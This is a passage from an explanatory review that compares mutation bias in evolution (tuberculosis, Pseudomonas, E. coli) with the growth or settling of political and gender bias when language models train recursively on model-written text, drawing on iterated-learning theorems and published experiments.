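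Tuberculosis data offer a way around this problem. *Transition bias influences the evolution of antibiotic resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* concerns resistance mutations in patients. Cano and colleagues report 1,755 transitions to 1,020 transversions in one dataset and 1,771 to 900 in another. One transition or either of two transversions can replace the amino acid methionine with isoleucine. All three mutations produce the same protein, so a better protein cannot explain an excess of transitions. For this replacement, the counts were 88 transitions to 49 transversions and 96 to 39, roughly four times the ratio expected without mutation bias.

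Transitions are only one part of an organism's mutation bias. In 2022 Cano and co-workers compared how often each of the six types of single-letter change occurred among adaptive mutations with separately measured mutation rates. The statistic β was close to 1, meaning a proportional effect, for tuberculosis bacteria evolving in patients and for *E. coli* and yeast evolving in the laboratory. The laboratory results are surprising, because several beneficial mutations often compete in such populations, and the simulations in the previous section predicted a weaker effect there. A large number of possible beneficial mutations may explain these results. In a theoretical model with unlimited sites for such mutations, the bias keeps its influence however many mutations arise.

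Human blood contains a similar example. As a person ages, the descendants of one mutated cell sometimes come to make up a large share of their blood. In the gene most often responsible, the most common mutation replaces a certain arginine with histidine. Replacing the same arginine with cysteine gives the cells a larger growth advantage, but that mutation arises less often.

In all these findings about adaptation, the bias affected which step a population took, but none of them shows a trend. A preference for transitions could not by itself produce a trend in GC content, because transitions can turn A into G and G back into A. Most of the cases also involve only one or a few beneficial changes, after which the organism can resist the drug or infect the new host.

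These cases also don't settle the dispute with Svensson and Berger over how often populations have to wait for new mutations. Stoltzfus and McCandlish included only changes that had evidently arisen as new mutations, which excludes adaptation from existing variation. Six of their ten natural cases concern resistance to a poison or a drug, where changing one DNA letter can be enough. There is strong evidence that mutation bias shapes adaptation of this kind, but it reveals little about how much of evolution works this way.

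### Genomes that do not follow their mutation bias

In most bacteria, mutation favours A–T pairs, the opposite of the bias caused by the mutT defect. Hershberg and Petrov argued in 2010, in *Evidence that mutation is universally biased towards AT in bacteria*, that this holds even in species whose DNA is rich in G and C, though later measurements found exceptions, including *Deinococcus radiodurans*. Composition does not simply follow mutation, or GC-rich bacteria would be rare. Bacterial GC content ranges from under 15% to over 75%, and ASU News' *ASU scientists explore mysteries behind diversity of DNA composition* (2018) gives 72% for *Streptomyces coelicolor*.

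The size of the mismatch is clearest in *P. aeruginosa*, whose genome is about 67% GC. According to *The properties of spontaneous mutations in the opportunistic pathogen Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a G–C pair in a normal strain is 1.52 times as likely to mutate to A–T as the reverse. Mutation alone would bring the genome to 1/(1 + 1.52), or about 40% GC. For it to stay at 67%, gains and losses of G–C pairs have to be equal:

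33 × 1 × (chance that a new G–C pair spreads) = 67 × 1.52 × (chance that a new A–T pair spreads).

A new G–C pair must therefore be about three times as likely to spread through the population as a new A–T pair. This threefold difference keeps the genome's composition 27 percentage points away from where mutation alone would take it. Mutation is biased in every generation, but the composition has settled at a level that depends on both the bias and whatever opposes it.

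Natural selection could explain the preference if, for example, G–C pairs made DNA more stable. Biased gene conversion could also explain it. When a cell repairs one stretch of DNA using a similar stretch as a template, it can copy a letter from one to the other. In many eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), this process favours G and C, so those letters spread without benefiting the organism. Hershberg and Petrov point to a sign of the same process in *E. coli*, where regions that recombine less tend to contain more A and T. Selection and biased gene conversion can leave similar patterns in a genome, but only selection would be adaptation.

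The bias may also have changed over time. In *P. aeruginosa* strains without mismatch repair, mutation favoured G–C pairs by a factor of 1.79, which on its own would lead to about 64% GC, close to the species' actual GC content. The study's hypothesis is that a species' composition depends partly on how common strains with working repair are. However, surveys of many bacteria have found little correlation between GC content and the presence of mismatch repair genes. *On the molecular mechanism of GC content variation among eubacterial genomes* reports a correlation with genes for DNA-copying enzymes. Bacteria with the gene dnaE2 tend to be above 50% GC, and those with polC tend to be below. This association between species doesn't show whether the enzymes caused the difference.

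### Reversing a long-standing bias

A long-standing mutation bias tends to use up the beneficial mutations in the class it favours. Changing the bias should therefore raise the share of new mutations that are beneficial, even if the new bias is no better suited to the environment than the old one.

In 2023, Sane and colleagues deleted a DNA repair gene, mutY, from *E. coli*. The deletion raised the overall mutation rate and shifted the mix towards transversions, whereas normal *E. coli* favours transitions. They let independent lines of both strains accumulate mutations with little selection, then measured the effects on fitness. A larger proportion of the new mutations was beneficial in the strain without mutY. A higher mutation rate alone would not change that proportion. Sane and colleagues attribute the difference to classes of mutation that had been rare under the ancestral bias.

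The result concerns the supply of adaptive mutations and does not show a trend in any trait. It suggests that a lasting bias gradually loses some of its influence on adaptation. The benefit of reversing the bias should also fade, as the helpful mutations it makes more common are used up. Cano and colleagues describe reversals as a temporary boost to adaptation.

### Traits that depend on many genes

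Almost all of this evidence concerns single letters of DNA. Answering Svensson's objection that familiar traits depend on many genes requires a different kind of measurement. In *Disentangling variational bias* (2025), Cai, Melo and Des Marais review studies that compare how new mutations make a set of traits vary with how those traits already vary in a natural population. If mutation shapes the variation available to selection, the two patterns should be similar.

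In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the pattern of new mutations in wing shape resembles the existing variation and also predicts how wings differ between related species, although researchers dispute how closely the patterns match. In another species, *Drosophila serrata*, the two patterns were roughly proportional, but new mutations produced variation in fewer directions than existed in the population. Cai and colleagues take this to mean that selection can break constraints imposed by mutation. Such comparisons show which combinations of traits vary most easily, but they do not isolate a steady push towards larger or smaller wings. Selection can also alter the pattern of new mutations. Cai and colleagues think biologists can probably treat that pattern as constant in most cases, but they say it is unclear over what timescale it changes.

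## The case that bias grows with each generation of training

In the evolutionary models, a mutation bias does not get stronger as its effects build up, but a bias in recursive training might. A model trained on slanted text could generate text with a stronger slant, and the next model would learn from that text. If each generation added more slant than the last, the deviation would compound.

The argument that bias grows is based on a theorem about chains of learners and on several experiments in which political or gender bias rose over rounds of training.

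### How a slight preference can take over

The theorem comes from Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They used iterated learning, a framework from cognitive science for studying how language and culture change as each generation learns from the one before. Each learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis it could adopt before it sees any examples. It then reads its predecessor's examples d and updates the probability of each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule:

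P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P₀(h).

Here P₀(h) is the prior, and P(d | h) is how likely those examples would be if h were true. The learner adopts the most probable hypothesis, generates examples from it and passes them to a new learner with the same prior. Each learner applies the prior again, so it acts as a recurrent bias.

Suppose each model in a chain trains on text written by the previous one and learns to use a certain phrase at one of two rates, either in 60% of the places where it would fit or in 40%. Each model starts with a 51% to 49% preference for the higher rate and sees four such places in its training text. If the phrase appears in two of them, the evidence is evenly balanced and the initial preference decides. The model therefore learns the lower rate only if the phrase appears once or not at all. A model with the lower rate will use the phrase at least twice 52% of the time, and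 its successor will then learn the higher rate. The opposite change happens only 18% of the time. In a long chain, about 75% of the models will therefore have the higher rate, although each one began with a preference of only 51%.

The share increases because each model always adopts the most probable hypothesis. If each model instead picked one at random in proportion to its probability, the share would settle at 51%, the level set by the prior. The rival view in the next section starts from this result.

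Ren and colleagues proved a stronger result for learners that adopt the most probable hypothesis. After enough generations, nearly all the probability is on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. This peak may be local, so the chain can stop before it reaches the hypothesis with the highest prior. If a filter rules out some hypotheses in every generation, the chain ends at a peak among those that remain. The proof treats the chain as a form of expectation-maximisation, a statistical algorithm in which no step can lower the quantity it is maximising, which here is the prior probability of the current hypothesis.

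The proof assumes that all learners share a prior, that each adopts its most probable hypothesis, and that each generates enough examples to represent that hypothesis well. Ren and colleagues accept that practical systems break some of these assumptions. They found the same pattern when different models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, took turns in the chain, so the priors may only need to be biased in the same direction.

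Too few examples make the chain erratic, but with very many, the evidence outweighs the prior and each learner stays close to its predecessor. Guo and colleagues argue that, for this reason, passing on 50,000 passages in their fine-tuning loop slows the growth of a bias without ending it. A developer who trains on billions of words of model-written text passes on far more, so by this reasoning the growth per generation could be very small.

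A chain can magnify the biases of neural networks even if they don't follow Bayes' rule. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik that ran for 300 generations, with ten small networks in each. The networks learned the meanings of quantity words, and earlier experiments had found that such networks have a bias towards "monotone" meanings. Unlike "exactly three", "some" is monotone, because if some dogs bark loudly, then some dogs bark. The chains started from random meanings and came to produce monotone ones.

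### Growth in chains of prompts

Most of Ren and colleagues' tests used in-context learning, in which a model's parameters stay fixed and it learns only from examples in its prompt. In one task, a model saw which combinations of objects turned on a light, stated a rule for each object, and generated new examples for the next round. They introduced a bias by naming one object "screen" and adding an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. This made rules containing "screen: off" more probable.

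The experiment used six strengths of planted bias. When the examples gave only weak evidence about the rule, five of the six drove the probability of "off" to about 1. Stronger evidence made the bias harder to amplify. In another version of the experiment, the original examples fitted "off" and a second answer equally well. The chains ended on "off" in 70% to 90% of runs with two versions of GPT-3.5 and with Claude 3 Haiku, but in 20% with Mixtral 8x7B.

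In a second task, a model invented acronyms, starting from 20 examples and writing 20 more in each round. Language models tend to favour common words, and the share of acronyms that were common words rose from 20% to 94% in one condition and from 50% to 96% in another. When the share started at 10%, it reached only 44% on average, with much more variation.

These are large effects, but 20 examples is very little text to pass from one generation to the next. The examples also moved towards a preference the model had from the start, and that preference could not strengthen because the model's parameters never changed.

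The one test that changed a model's parameters used Meta's Llama-2-7B. In each round the model wrote several answers, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and training made the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. The answers grew longer from round to round and ended much longer than those of a model trained without this loop. However, the ranking model may have favoured long answers, so this test can't separate the learner's bias from selection.

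### Growth when models train on model-written text

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, ran an early test of political slant. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 1,518 US news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. For each 64-token block of an article, the model then generated the next 64 tokens. These continuations became the next training set, and the process repeated for ten generations. A separate classifier labelled the political leaning of the generated text.

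Before GPT-2 was fine-tuned, the classifier labelled 46.8% of its articles right-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised this to 53.7%, and training on model-written text raised it further, to a peak of 67.6% in the sixth generation, after which it stabilised. A third of the total rise came before the model had trained on any of its own text. The centrist share stayed at about 35% while the model trained on its own text, so the left-leaning share must have fallen from about 11% to almost nothing. The rise may have stopped because hardly any left-leaning articles remained to be replaced.

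GPT-2 always wrote the most likely next token, which probably contributed to the rise. If a model gives one wording a 55% chance and its alternative 45%, this method produces the first wording every time, and the alternative never reaches the next model's training data. This resembles the rule in Ren and colleagues' theorem, where each learner adopts only its most probable hypothesis. The text also deteriorated and was largely incoherent by the tenth generation, so in later rounds a classifier trained on human news was labelling articles very unlike its training data.

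Wang and colleagues also used a simulation to argue that bias can grow without chance losses from small samples. Each simulated model learned from 100,000 data points and gave more weight to those to which its predecessor assigned a high probability. Over ten generations, the results moved towards the original model's bias and became more concentrated, whereas they stayed stable without the weighting.

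The weighting makes a preference count twice. If a model generates one kind of text twice as often as another and also gives it twice the weight in training, the next model will generate it four times as often, and the one after that sixteen times. This compounding comes from the weighting rule. Ordinary language-model training has no explicit weights of this kind, and the simulation does not show that a model's existing bias has the same effect.

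Proskurina and colleagues ran a more detailed test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, using the same number for each of 28 professions but not balancing the numbers of men and women within each profession. They then trained the model on its own text for five rounds.

The researchers produced that text in two ways. In seeded generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, so on average it wrote about half of each text. In few-shot generation, the researchers gave it three human-written biographies from one profession, and it wrote a complete new one. They combined each method with both training designs described earlier, recursive contamination (continuing from the latest model) and iterative regeneration (restarting from an earlier checkpoint).

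To measure bias, they asked the model to choose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each of the 28 professions, they calculated how much the model's accuracy differed between men's and women's biographies, then combined the differences into one gap. Differences in opposite directions do not cancel, and large ones count most. The table shows this gap in percentage points, along with a control in which the model kept training on the human biographies.

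| Round | Continuing, seeded | Continuing, few-shot | Restarting, seeded | Restarting, few-shot | Human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 | – |

The control is the best evidence that model-written text caused the gap to grow. The gap stayed between 11 and 13 points when the model trained only on human text, but rose in the first round of all four other runs. In the seeded run that continued from the latest model, it rose from 13.2 to 19.4. That run's score on SoFA, a second measure that tests how unevenly a model treats gender stereotypes, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02.

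The few-shot run that continued from the latest model is harder to fit into this account. Its gap rose to 18.8 and then fell to 13.5, almost where it began, but the gaps for individual professions had changed. The gap for attorneys rose from 20.5 points in favour of men to 43.8 and then almost disappeared, while the gap for teachers grew from under 1 point to 25 in favour of women. The model also lost general ability. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Its accuracy at identifying professions fell from 80% to 72%, so some gaps may have closed because it was becoming less able to tell professions apart.

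Even in the seeded run, the result depends on the measure. The share of sentence pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped version rose from 58% to 61% in the first round, but ended at 56%. A measure of how well the model predicts men's and women's biographies moved steadily, but it moved almost as far in the human-text control. SoFA has no such control, so repeated training on a narrow set of biographies could account for part of its increase.

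### Whether bias comes before degradation

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. If so, a developer who watched only general performance could miss the growing bias.

In the first round of the seeded run that continued from the latest model, the gap rose by nearly 3 points while MMLU barely changed, which supports this. But the largest increase, from 15.9 to 20.4, came in the fourth round, after MMLU had fallen from 42% to 36%, and MMLU ended at 32%. The researchers also cite improving perplexity as a sign that the model seemed healthy, but they measured it on each round's training data, and a model can easily predict text that increasingly resembles its own output.

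In the human-text control, MMLU was 34.6% after four extra rounds of training on human biographies, compared with 33.8% in the seeded run. Most of the seeded run's drop in MMLU therefore came from repeated training on a small set of biographies, whoever wrote them. The gap, however, was 12.6 points in the control and 20.4 in the seeded run, which supports the idea that bias and loss of ability can have different causes, even though they appeared together.

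Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining 66 fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. Of its 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights correlated with changes in political bias and 1,033 had weights correlated with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, and unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 by chance. An overlap this close to chance gives little sign of a common mechanism, although correlations cannot establish that these neurons caused either change.

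### When the slant shrinks or reverses

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) found that recursive training can also reduce a political slant. They built five datasets of tweets by US senators, ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. In each of 20 generations, they fine-tuned a fresh base model with 1 to 2 billion parameters on a growing pool of human and model-written tweets. A larger model scored the political leaning of the output from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right).

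Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing datasets both led to more moderate tweets. A moderately left-wing dataset led to tweets further left, and a moderately right-wing one led to tweets that leaned left. The models mostly kept writing about politics, but neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones. When the researchers excluded neutral tweets, the shift to the left was clearer.

A single pull towards a point slightly left of neutral could produce all of these results. Suppose that point is 45 on the 100-point scale. Tweets that start at 20 would become more moderate, those that start at 48 would move away from neutral, and those that start at 52 would cross to the other side. A researcher who tested only the second dataset would report that recursive training amplifies bias.

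These results show that bias amplification is not a general property of recursive training. They do not refute the growth view, because Kovač and colleagues used a fresh base model in every generation, kept all earlier data and added new human tweets, each of which could restrain growth. The direction of the shift also depends on the model. GPT-2 moved to the right when it trained on balanced news, whereas all four models that Kovač and colleagues used had some tendency to move left.

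Part of the disagreement is about what counts as growth. Wang and colleagues state that bias amplification persists even when collapse does not. But in their main experiment, keeping 10% of the human articles in each round brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9%, below GPT-2's original level. Keeping all earlier data had a similar effect. Their claim depends on another run, in which all the human articles came from centrist outlets. The share of centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even though the researchers kept 10% of the human articles. This is amplification relative to a balanced mix of outlets, but the output was getting closer to the human text the model trained on, which is the baseline for the deviation d.

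### Whether the growth compounds

None of the overall measures in these training experiments shows clear compounding. GPT-2's slant levelled off after six generations. In the seeded run that continued from the latest model, SoFA rose by 0.07 to 0.14 each round, which is closer to accumulation. In the restarting runs, most of the rise in the gender gap came in the first round or two.

In the seeded, continuing run, the accuracy gap for nurses does seem to compound. From the second round on, it went from 8 points to 16, 25 and then 43, always in favour of women. However, only about 9% of the nurses in the test set were men, so a few biographies could change the result considerably. In the seeded run with restarts, the same gap went from 8 points to 49 and back to 12 in consecutive rounds. Proskurina and colleagues report one figure per round, with no range across repeated runs, so the pattern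 for nurses could be due to chance.

Five rounds on a half-billion-parameter model are too few to tell whether such a rise would continue. Larger models might also behave differently. Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, but their loop included selection by a ranking model. The other training experiments used models of 2 billion parameters or fewer. The gender gap did rise consistently at first, when the model began to train on its own text. A test of compounding would need many repeated chains, more rounds and a human-text control for every measure.

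## The case that outputs settle at a level set by the learner

In the previous section's phrase example, a 51% preference grew to a share of about 75% because every model adopted its most probable hypothesis. Researchers who expect outputs to settle instead consider learners that pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability. In their view, recursive training moves outputs towards a level that depends on the learner, so a bias grows if it starts below that level and shrinks if it starts above it.

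### A chain of learners forgets where it started

Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved the central theorem in *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents*. Each learner in their model hears utterances from one predecessor, updates its prior by Bayes' rule, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and speaks to the next learner. If all the learners share a prior, the probability that a learner far down the chain speaks a given language equals the prior probability of that language, whatever language the first learner spoke.

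With two languages, the long-run share of the first is

(chance of switching to it) / (chance of switching to it + chance of switching away).

This has the same form as u/(u + v), the level at which two-way mutation settles without selection. In the phrase example, a model with the lower rate is followed by one with the higher rate 43.7% of the time, and the reverse happens 42.0% of the time. The formula gives 43.7/(43.7 + 42.0), or 51%, the same as the initial preference.

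The prior acts in every generation, but the original data enter the chain only once, so their influence fades as each learner passes on a new sample. The distance between the distribution of outputs and the prior therefore shrinks by a roughly constant factor each generation, and the prior is the only distribution that another round of learning leaves unchanged.

The theorem requires each learner to be right about how its predecessor turns a language into utterances. It also requires that the chain can eventually reach any language from any other. If two languages share no utterances and speakers make no errors, every learner recovers its predecessor's language, so the chain never leaves the language it started with.

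The amount of data does not affect the final distribution. Griffiths and Kalish simulated learners choosing among 260 tiny languages. Four of these were compositional: parts of an utterance corresponded to parts of its meaning. Compositional languages made up about half of a long chain when their combined prior probability was 50%, and hardly ever appeared when it was 1%. When learners heard more utterances, they kept the same language for longer, but the overall proportions did not change.

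Guo and colleagues describe the theorem as implying that self-training "monotonically amplifies prior biases". This is true only if the favoured trait starts out less common in the chain than it is under the prior. If human writers already use a phrase more often than it occurs under the prior, the theorem implies that its use will decline.

### How the amount of text sets the speed

Suppose a phrase has two forms, A and B, and a learner has to estimate how often to use A. A convenient prior for this is the Beta distribution, a curve over all possible rates with two parameters, a and b. (Here b is not the recurrent bias.) The parameters work like imaginary examples. A learner with a = 9 and b = 1 behaves as if it had already seen nine uses of A and one of B. If it then reads n real examples, of which a share p are A, its average estimate is

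(n × p + a) / (n + a + b).

The learner writes A at this rate on average, so the same formula gives the next generation's rate. It can be rearranged as

p(next) = (1 − u − v) × p(now) + u,

where u = a/(n + a + b) and v = b/(n + a + b). This is the equation for two-way mutation, and it settles at a/(a + b), or 90%. The restoring rate is 10/(n + 10). The table shows the average rate for chains that start from human text in which 60% of the uses are A.

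| Examples per generation | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 | Generations for the gap to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.7% | 78.4% | 90.0% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 60.3% | 62.8% | 78.9% | 70 |
| 1,000,000 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 69,000 |

With 100 examples, the prior adds 2.7 percentage points per generation and removes 9% of the accumulated deviation. With 1,000 examples, it adds 0.3 points and removes 1%. Both chains level off 30 points above the human rate. A bias too small to notice in one generation can therefore have the same final effect as one nine times as large, but reaching that level may take far more generations than anyone will run.

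These speeds assume a prior with the weight of only ten examples. For a language model, the prior includes everything that makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Guo and colleagues list preferences for frequent words, simple patterns and text that is coherent over short stretches. If the model restarts from the same base each generation, the prior also includes what the base learned in its original training. If that original training has as much weight as the new text, half the gap could close in a single generation.

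The calculation changes if training continues from the latest model, because each generation's examples become part of the prior for the next. A prior with the weight of 10 examples has the weight of 110 after one generation and 210 after two. The average rate rises from 60% to 62.7% in the first generation and then stays there, because each model's prior already matches the text it generates. An ideal Bayesian learner trained this way would therefore add its original bias only once.

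Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, showed that if each learner adopts the average of its updated distribution, the chain is exactly a model from population genetics, the Wright–Fisher model with mutation. The number of examples corresponds to population size, and the prior to mutation. *Words as alleles* (2010) develops the same connection for language change.

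A finite chain still drifts randomly around its final level. If learners pick their rates at random from the updated distribution, the rates across many long chains have the same distribution as the prior. With a = 9 and b = 1, half of them would be above 93% and one in twenty would be below 72%.

The prior's shape can matter as much as its average. With a = 0.09 and b = 0.01, the average still approaches 90%, but most of the prior's probability is very close to 0% or 100%. About nine chains in ten end up using almost only A, and the rest almost only B. A researcher who watched one chain go from 60% to 100% might report amplification, even though the average over many chains was approaching 90%.

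### Learners that adopt the likeliest hypothesis

The result is different if each learner adopts the single most probable rate. With the same prior, that rate is

(n × p + 8) / (n + 8),

which heads for 100% because the prior's peak is at 100%. With 100 examples per generation, the gap halves in about nine generations. This is the kind of learner in Ren and colleagues' theorem, where the chain ends at a peak of the prior. The increase still gets smaller each time, so even here the bias levels off and does not compound. The growth and settling views therefore disagree mainly about where the level is and how far it lies from human text.

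When such learners choose among a few separate hypotheses, the size of their initial preference may not matter. In the phrase example, any preference for the higher rate between just over 50% and 69% leads to the same long-run share of about 75%. Griffiths and Kalish similarly found that, over a wide range of priors in their two-language case, the final share depended only on how much the languages overlapped and how often speakers made errors.

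It is unclear which kind of learner a language model resembles. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network's parameters in small steps, can amount to choosing the most likely hypothesis. But for a language model, a hypothesis is a complete set of parameters, which can represent a rate of 60% as easily as one of 100%. The rate the model passes on then depends on how it generates text. A model that picks each word at random according to its probabilities passes on roughly the rate it has learned, while one that always writes the most likely word, as GPT-2 did in Wang and colleagues' experiment, passes on only the majority form.

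Most language models also learn from more than one predecessor. Griffiths and Kalish extended their theorem to a large population, but each learner in it still hears only one randomly chosen speaker. In later mathematical models where learners hear several speakers, the outcome does not depend on the prior alone. These may be closer to real recursive training, because web text comes from many language models.

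### Tests with people and GPT-4

Reali and Griffiths tested the theory on students who learned invented names for six objects. Each object appeared ten times, and most objects had two names. The students then chose between the names ten times per object. After one generation they seemed to copy what they had seen. When the rarer name had appeared four times out of ten, they chose it 4.7 times on average, and when it had appeared once, 0.9 times.

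Reali and Griffiths then ran ten chains of five students. Each student's choices set the name frequencies for the next. By the fourth generation, every student used only one name for each object. They concluded that people have a bias towards regular language that is too weak to see in one generation. A model that drew each rate at random from the updated distribution predicted the next student's choices better than one that used the distribution's average.

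The best-fitting prior, however, had a and b both equal to 0.026. By the formula above, a learner with this prior hardly changes the average rate. Much of the loss of names would then come from random drift in samples of only ten, and a lost name would have little chance of returning. So the experiment is better evidence that variety is lost than that the average shifts in a particular direction.

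The same procedure gave a different result for coin flips. The first students in each chain saw nine heads and one tail, or the reverse, and predicted ten more flips. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved towards an even split, presumably because people expect coins to be fair.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-4. In one task, GPT-4 received a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. A program then picked a random age between 1 and the prediction, and GPT-4 made a new prediction from that age. The researchers ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task and estimated that lifespan predictions settled after two rounds and film earnings predictions after eleven.

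A test by Zhu and Griffiths gives only modest support to the idea that the final distributions were GPT-4's priors. They used one set of the distributions to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about cause and effect. For causes that produce an effect, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller typical error.

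GPT-4's estimates for coin flips moved towards 0% or 100% heads, whereas people's predictions had moved towards an even split. The final level can therefore differ between learners even on similar tasks.

These chains match the theorem's assumptions unusually well because GPT-4's parameters never changed and a program generated each round's data by a known rule. Zhu and Griffiths warn, however, that neural networks in training are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

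### A claimed equilibrium for gender bias

Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, tested whether gender bias settles at a particular level in text that a model generates itself. They gave Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, 50 instructions such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse". The model wrote five new instructions from each one, and the researchers repeated this for three rounds. They did not retrain the model, so the experiment tests repeated prompting rather than recursive training.

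The study began with three sets of instructions, chosen to have low, medium and high bias. Its meaning-based measure of bias is the share of instructions that are much closer in meaning to typical "male" instructions than to typical "female" ones, or the reverse. Its word-based measure is the share of gendered instructions that pair a pronoun with a stereotyped job.

| Starting set | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
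|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Meaning | 0.080 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.109 |
| Medium | Meaning | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| High | Meaning | 0.273 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.203 |
| Low | Words | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.342 |
| Medium | Words | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.557 | 0.579 |
| High | Words | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.542 | 0.535 |

Kattamuri and colleagues conclude from the meaning-based measure that the model has an equilibrium between 0.11 and 0.13. The low and medium sets ended close to that range, but the high set was still at 0.203. If the equilibrium is 0.12, the high set had moved a little under halfway to it. With more rounds, it might have moved the rest of the way or settled at a higher level.

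For the medium set, the word-based measure rose while the meaning-based measure fell. For the high set, the word-based measure hardly changed. The word-based measure could be approaching a fixed level, since the medium and high sets stayed near 0.55 and the low set was rising towards them, but three rounds are too few to tell. A third measure, based on a simple classifier trained on the generated instructions, was 0.424 for the low set, 0.140 for the medium set and 0.057 for the high set, so by this measure the set that started with the least bias ended with the most. Both the direction of the change and the ranking of the sets depend on the measure used.

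### Eight models trained on one another's text

*A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports a test in which the models do train. The test used eight open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from six organisations. In each generation, the models continued short passages of human text, and the researchers mixed these continuations into a pool of 2,100 texts. Every model then trained on that pool, starting again from its own base version. Most runs lasted five generations, but one in which all the models supplied equal shares lasted ten.

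The clearest change was in function words, such as "the", "of" and "it". The table shows how many of the 20 most common ones the models wrote per thousand words. In the two runs with human text, Microsoft's Phi-2 model wrote half of the model-generated text. For the run in the last row, the researchers changed how the models generated text.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
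| Equal shares | 211 | 154 | 115 | 95 | 83 | 78 | 74 |
| One quarter human text | 211 | 157 | 128 | 111 | 102 | 100 | – |
| One half human text | 211 | 166 | 142 | 129 | 122 | 119 | – |
| Equal shares, no penalties on repeated words | 302 | 318 | 332 | 335 | 339 | – | – |

The first row is close to the textbook pattern for levelling off. The gap between the current rate and 74 roughly halved each generation, shrinking from 137 to 80, 41, 21, 9 and 4 over the first five. A broader measure, distance from the starting text, shows the same slowdown. The models moved 83 units in the first five generations and 15 in the next five. They kept moving in nearly the same direction, and all eight moved together.

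The text at this level was poor. It had longer words and fewer articles and pronouns, and many passages ended in strings of loosely related words. Its average perplexity, measured with a larger version of GPT-2, rose from about 93 to 495 in five generations. But the models did not collapse onto a few repeated texts.

The rate fell because of the generation settings, not the models' own preferences. The settings penalised words that a passage had already used, and function words are repeated most. Without these penalties, the rate rose instead, from 302 function words per thousand to 339 in four generations. The models also began to repeat themselves, and by the fourth generation a filter was rejecting about half of their texts, so the researchers had to stop.

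This breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. A Bayesian learner whose model of the data included the penalties would correct for them when estimating how often its predecessor would have written "the" without them. The models in this experiment learned from the penalised text without that correction, and the penalties applied again when they generated text. The generation settings therefore reintroduced the bias each round, so the final level depended on both training and generation, not just on the learner's prior.

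Changing which model wrote most of the pool mainly affected how fast the models changed. When Liu and Han raised Phi-2's share from an equal eighth to 90% in the main runs, the other models' text did not move closer to Phi-2's. After five generations, the group was about two and a half generations behind where it was with equal shares. With Phi-2 at half, it was about one generation behind. Phi-2 changed more slowly when it supplied so much of the text, which probably slowed the others. When Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B supplied half, the group did not slow down.

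Liu and Han also conclude that human text delays the models along the same route. When half of the pool was human, the models were 1.7 generations behind a comparable run without human text and hardly strayed from its path. If human text only delayed the models, they would eventually reach the same level as those trained without it. But the function-word counts suggest that human text may have raised the final level too. With half human text, the rate fell by 45, then 24, 13, 7 and 3. If the falls kept halving, the rate would settle at about 116, far above 74. Progress along the route also slowed, from 0.7 of a generation in the second round to 0.2 in the fifth. Liu and Han ran each human-text condition only once and stopped after five generations, which is too early to tell whether the models would reach the same level.

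## The case that a trait persists or fades

Unlike the growth and settling views, the third view starts from a model that adds nothing of its own to what it learns. If a phrase appears 11 times per million words in the training text, the model uses it at the same rate, and so does the next model. The recurrent bias b is then zero, so a deviation already in the text can only persist or fade.

### Why a faithful copier adds nothing

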